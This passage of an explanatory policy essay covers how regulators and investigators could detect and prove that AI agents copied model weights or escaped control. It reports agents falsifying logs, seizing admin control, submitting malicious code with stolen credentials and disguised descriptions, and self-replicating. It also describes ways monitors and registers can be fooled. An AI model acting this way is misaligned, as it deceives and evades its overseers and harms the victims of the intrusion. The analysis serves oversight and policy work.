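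The improvement comes from the register, which rules out 999 of every 1,000 innocent runs before the monitor is applied, and not from any change in the monitor's accuracy. The odds that a run is a breach start at about 1 to 1,000,000. An unregistered destination multiplies them by 1,000, and an alarm multiplies them by another 990 (99% divided by 0.1%), which makes them about even. So a check on authorisation and a check on behaviour can be useful together even when each is far too weak to use alone.

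This multiplication works only if the two checks' errors are independent. The monitor is probably also more likely to flag a copy to an unfamiliar address, so it might wrongly flag 1% of the innocent unregistered runs instead of 0.1%. That would produce about 100 false alarms, and only one alarm in eleven would be real.

The example also assumes that the register is complete, correct and out of the agents' reach. If operators fall behind on updating it and 500,000 innocent runs go to unlisted destinations, there will be 500 false alarms a day. It would be worse if three of the ten breaches went to a registered destination, such as the contractor's folder in the split-work case, because the monitor would never check them. An intruder who can add an address to the register can make any copy look approved.

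Anthropic has carried out a search on this scale. After finding that some hacking exercises had been connected to the internet by mistake, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found four incidents and nothing else as severe. The incidents involved seven runs, or roughly one in every 1.3 million that Claude reviewed.

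Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, so finding them again is some evidence that the search works. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one because it did not include a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found that set only while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. Nobody knows how many breaches both searches missed. A developer can estimate its monitor's catch rate by planting known breaches in the records and counting how many the monitor finds, but planted breaches may be easier to spot than real ones.

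### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Once somebody suspects a breach, an investigator has to work out what happened. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, examined about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 of AI credits, which OpenAI provided free.

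The investigators' first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so it was a poor guide to what the other agents had been doing. A second, larger batch covered agents that had used the main message board. To see how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

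Agents had also falsified some of the records. The automated search for altered entries missed several, and the investigators couldn't rule out changes subtler than the small tests they found.

The message board raised a similar worry. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of a cluster that ran the service, and OpenAI copied the board's contents the next day. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but a defence lawyer would stress that they had the opportunity. Developers can mostly avoid this problem by sending each log entry straight to storage where no agent can edit or delete it.

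The transcripts were far too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens each. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. These readers made mistakes, and one invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

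In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader check the first one's work, and it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the message board. The other agents on the board had no authority to approve anything, so the second reader made the same mistake about authorisation as the attackers. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their readers had lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

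The investigation was also narrow. It covered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and a period that OpenAI had defined. Its scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers. They therefore couldn't replay the attack with changed facts, the way AISI did with Mythos 5. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is much less useful for deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented, which is the question in California's lawsuit.

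### Who chooses the investigator

Critics argued that the investigation wasn't truly independent, since OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the work and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI handed over much more data than it first planned to, but the critics are right about the incentives, because the investigators depended on the company for future invitations in a way that air-crash investigators don't depend on airlines.

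Other reviews have had similar terms. Anthropic could veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated.

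Evaluators with deep access may still be unable to show the public their proof. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is legitimate. Courts protect trade secrets by letting a judge and the parties see them in private, but a voluntary review has no judge to examine the evidence this way.

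METR has proposed a more systematic approach, in which AI companies would log every incident where an agent acts against its users' or developer's intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, a deep investigation of the worst incidents. METR had documented 44 incidents of this kind at major developers by May 2026. The investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents had deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause in the model's training.

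METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, so METR also suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts. The Hugging Face investigation was narrow. METR's agreement with Anthropic over the hacking exercises is closer to a full investigation, since it runs for at least eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

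Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A claim about copying could be much more specific than most safety claims. For example, an inspector could disprove the claim "Every copy of these weights is on one of these 14 machines" by finding a copy on any other machine. Proving it is harder, because no inspector can look at every machine in the world.

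### Making the operator show its paperwork

Normally, whoever makes an accusation has to prove it. In an American civil case, that usually means showing it is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case, proving it beyond reasonable doubt. Even when the invented monitor uses its register, its alarms are only about as likely to be right as wrong. An alarm could justify an investigation, but it would barely support a civil claim and would fall far short of the proof needed for a conviction.

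Export control makes this easier by attaching conditions to licences. A US licence covers only the transaction, end use and end users described in it, according to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs*. BIS requires the licence holder to give any conditions in writing to the people they apply to, and some licences require a signed acknowledgement. If the applicant lied to get the licence, BIS treats it as void from the day of issue.

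A condition can replace a fact that is hard to prove with one that is easy to prove. Western had controlled equipment in storage in China, and its licences required somebody to enter the locked container and inspect the equipment every week. BIS alleged that nobody did so for 26 weeks in 2000, which made 78 violations across three licences, according to Mondaq's *Failure to Follow License Provisos Leads to $19 Million Penalty*. For those charges, BIS didn't need to show that anyone had misused the equipment.

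A permission to copy model weights could have a similar condition, such as requiring a named person to check every week that they can still shut the copy down, and to record the result. A missing entry would then be a breach in itself, and an inspector could find it without reading any transcripts.

Conditions like this depend on records, which exporters must keep for five years under BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*. Once a government agency asks for a record, even informally, the exporter can't destroy it without the agency's written permission. Under the regulations in BIS (2011), falsifying or concealing a material fact during an investigation was a separate violation, so officials could punish a cover-up even when they couldn't prove the original offence.

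When an agent copies a model, the useful record is short: which model was copied, where to, who approved the copy, which agent made it, and when the copy shut down. Keeping every full transcript for five years would cost far more. A sensible rule might require the short record for every copy and the full transcript only for copies a monitor has flagged.

A presumption can also shift the burden of proof to the operator. Once the authority proves one simple fact, a second fact is presumed true unless the operator disproves it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) created a presumption of this kind for AI chips. Chip foundries often couldn't tell whether a customer's design exceeded the performance limits in the control list. The customer might lie, or the contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the design.

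BIS told foundries and chip-packaging companies to presume that certain chips were controlled and needed a licence for every destination. The presumption applied to logic chips made with the "16/14 nanometer node" or a smaller one, or with a non-planar transistor design, according to the law firm WSGR. BIS chose the manufacturing process as a trigger because a foundry can verify it immediately. Companies could overcome the presumption in three ways. In one, an approved or authorised chip designer attested that the chips were below the limit, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

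BIS presumed that a chip was controlled, not that anybody had broken the law. A red line on copying could go further. If a model was found at a destination missing from the register, the law would presume that the copy was unauthorised until the operator produced an approval. An operator with good records could do this in minutes, but one with no records would probably lose, much as a manufacturer can't claim that a part is general-purpose without documents from the time of its design.

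In the invented example, though, 9,990 of the 10,000 unregistered runs were innocent, so this presumption would be wrong 99.9% of the time. It would be fair only if registering a destination were so quick that hardly any legitimate operator skipped it. If operators registered the destinations for 99% of those innocent runs, about 100 innocent runs would remain unregistered, alongside the 10 breaches. Even then, the presumption would suit fines and the loss of a licence better than prison, because criminal courts presume innocence. It is easiest to justify for unreleased weights, because few legitimate copies exist and the developer should know where each one is.

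Researchers also need permission to let agents try to replicate, or experiments like Palisade's would be breaches. They could register each test in advance, naming the model, the machines, the dates and a responsible person. Export control has no exact equivalent, but some of its exemptions work similarly, such as the ACE exception for cybersecurity tools, the lists of approved companies in the January 2025 chip rule and the exemption for trusted partners in June 2026.

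An exemption for testing should cover only specified machines, not everything the agent does. Under that rule, registering the ExploitGym tests would not have excused the attack on Hugging Face. The list of tests would also have to be kept secret from the agents, since an agent that could read it might behave well only during the listed tests.

### Names for customers and agents

A register is of little use if the names in it are false. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would also have required providers to report any of these customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

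Identity checks would mainly hinder an agent that has escaped and needs to rent a machine. AISI's replication tests include passing such checks, so developers can estimate how long they are likely to remain an obstacle. The checks would do nothing about an agent that misuses its operator's genuine account.

Some researchers also want each agent to carry an identifier that, like a number plate, links it to a responsible person or company. A website that noticed an agent misbehaving could then trace its operator. If each copy's identifier also named the agent that created it, an operator could count all the copies descended from one agent. Any limit on the total number of copies would require this count. The legal proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* to register agents created by other agents would need something similar.

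An agent that is breaking its rules has good reason to leave its identifier off. Number plates work because police can stop a car that doesn't have one, but a website often can't tell an unlabelled agent from a human visitor. Cloud providers are better placed, because they could refuse to start an AI model for any customer who doesn't name a responsible person. But they would have to recognise that the customer was running a model, which may mean inspecting what is on the rented machine.

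### Looking for rogue agents from outside

People outside the AI companies could also look for escaped agents in public data. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists and a review of the methods investigators use to track hackers and weapons programmes. It lists 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave, and rates how feasible each is to collect and how much it would reveal. Five of the 12 are below.

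| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of odd AI behaviour that users have posted | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or replication | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Public code repositories and leaked passwords | High | Medium |
| Constant activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

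The most important evidence that an agent has crossed a red line on replication is also the hardest for outsiders to collect. They can look for new servers in public internet records, but only the cloud provider can see which customer started them. If regulators had access to the provider's records, the rating would change from low to high, which is a good argument for giving them the right to request those records.

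Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable place to look, because a highly capable agent needs a lot of computing power each time it reasons and only a few cloud providers worldwide can supply it. That makes sense for an agent based on one of the largest models, but it is less convincing for smaller ones, since Qwen3.6-27B replicated in Palisade's tests and needs only one graphics processor. Bollinger and colleagues accept that an agent running entirely on local machines leaves much less for outsiders to see.

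Their methods were also untested when they published in June 2026, as they acknowledge. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks later would have been a hard test because the agents coordinated on a service inside OpenAI. An outsider watching public data would have missed the days of planning but might have noticed some strange uploads.

### Cost, privacy and people who keep no records

Detecting and proving a breach costs money. California alleges at least 80 losses of control. Analyzing each one as the Hugging Face attack was analyzed would have cost about $32 million in AI credits alone. Most of those incidents were presumably much smaller, and keeping a short record of each copy costs little. But investigators will need AI to read the records in any large case, and the cost will grow as agents produce more text.

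A large developer can pay for a compliance department more easily than a five-person company. Lists of approved companies may add to this advantage, because established firms know the officials and can get onto the lists first. Legislators could limit the heaviest duties to companies that hold unreleased weights for models above some level of ability. Most small firms use other companies' models and would then have little to register, though a small developer with a very capable model would still face the full cost.

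Privacy is harder to protect, because agents' transcripts contain customers' emails, medical questions and business plans, and a cloud provider that inspects rented machines for AI models will see whatever else is on them. Keeping only the short records would help. A central register of every place that holds unreleased weights would also be dangerous, because thieves could use it to find them. Each developer could instead keep its own list and regularly send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the list that reveals nothing useful about its contents. If the developer later altered an old list, its fingerprint would no longer match the one the regulator holds.

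These measures do little about somebody who runs a public model on their own computer. That person has no cloud provider, can switch off every log and has no commercial reason to register anything. If their agent starts copying itself onto other people's machines, the first useful records will probably come from the victims, or from a company that rented the agent a server. A presumption of breach, which the operator has to rebut, can't help until investigators have found the operator.
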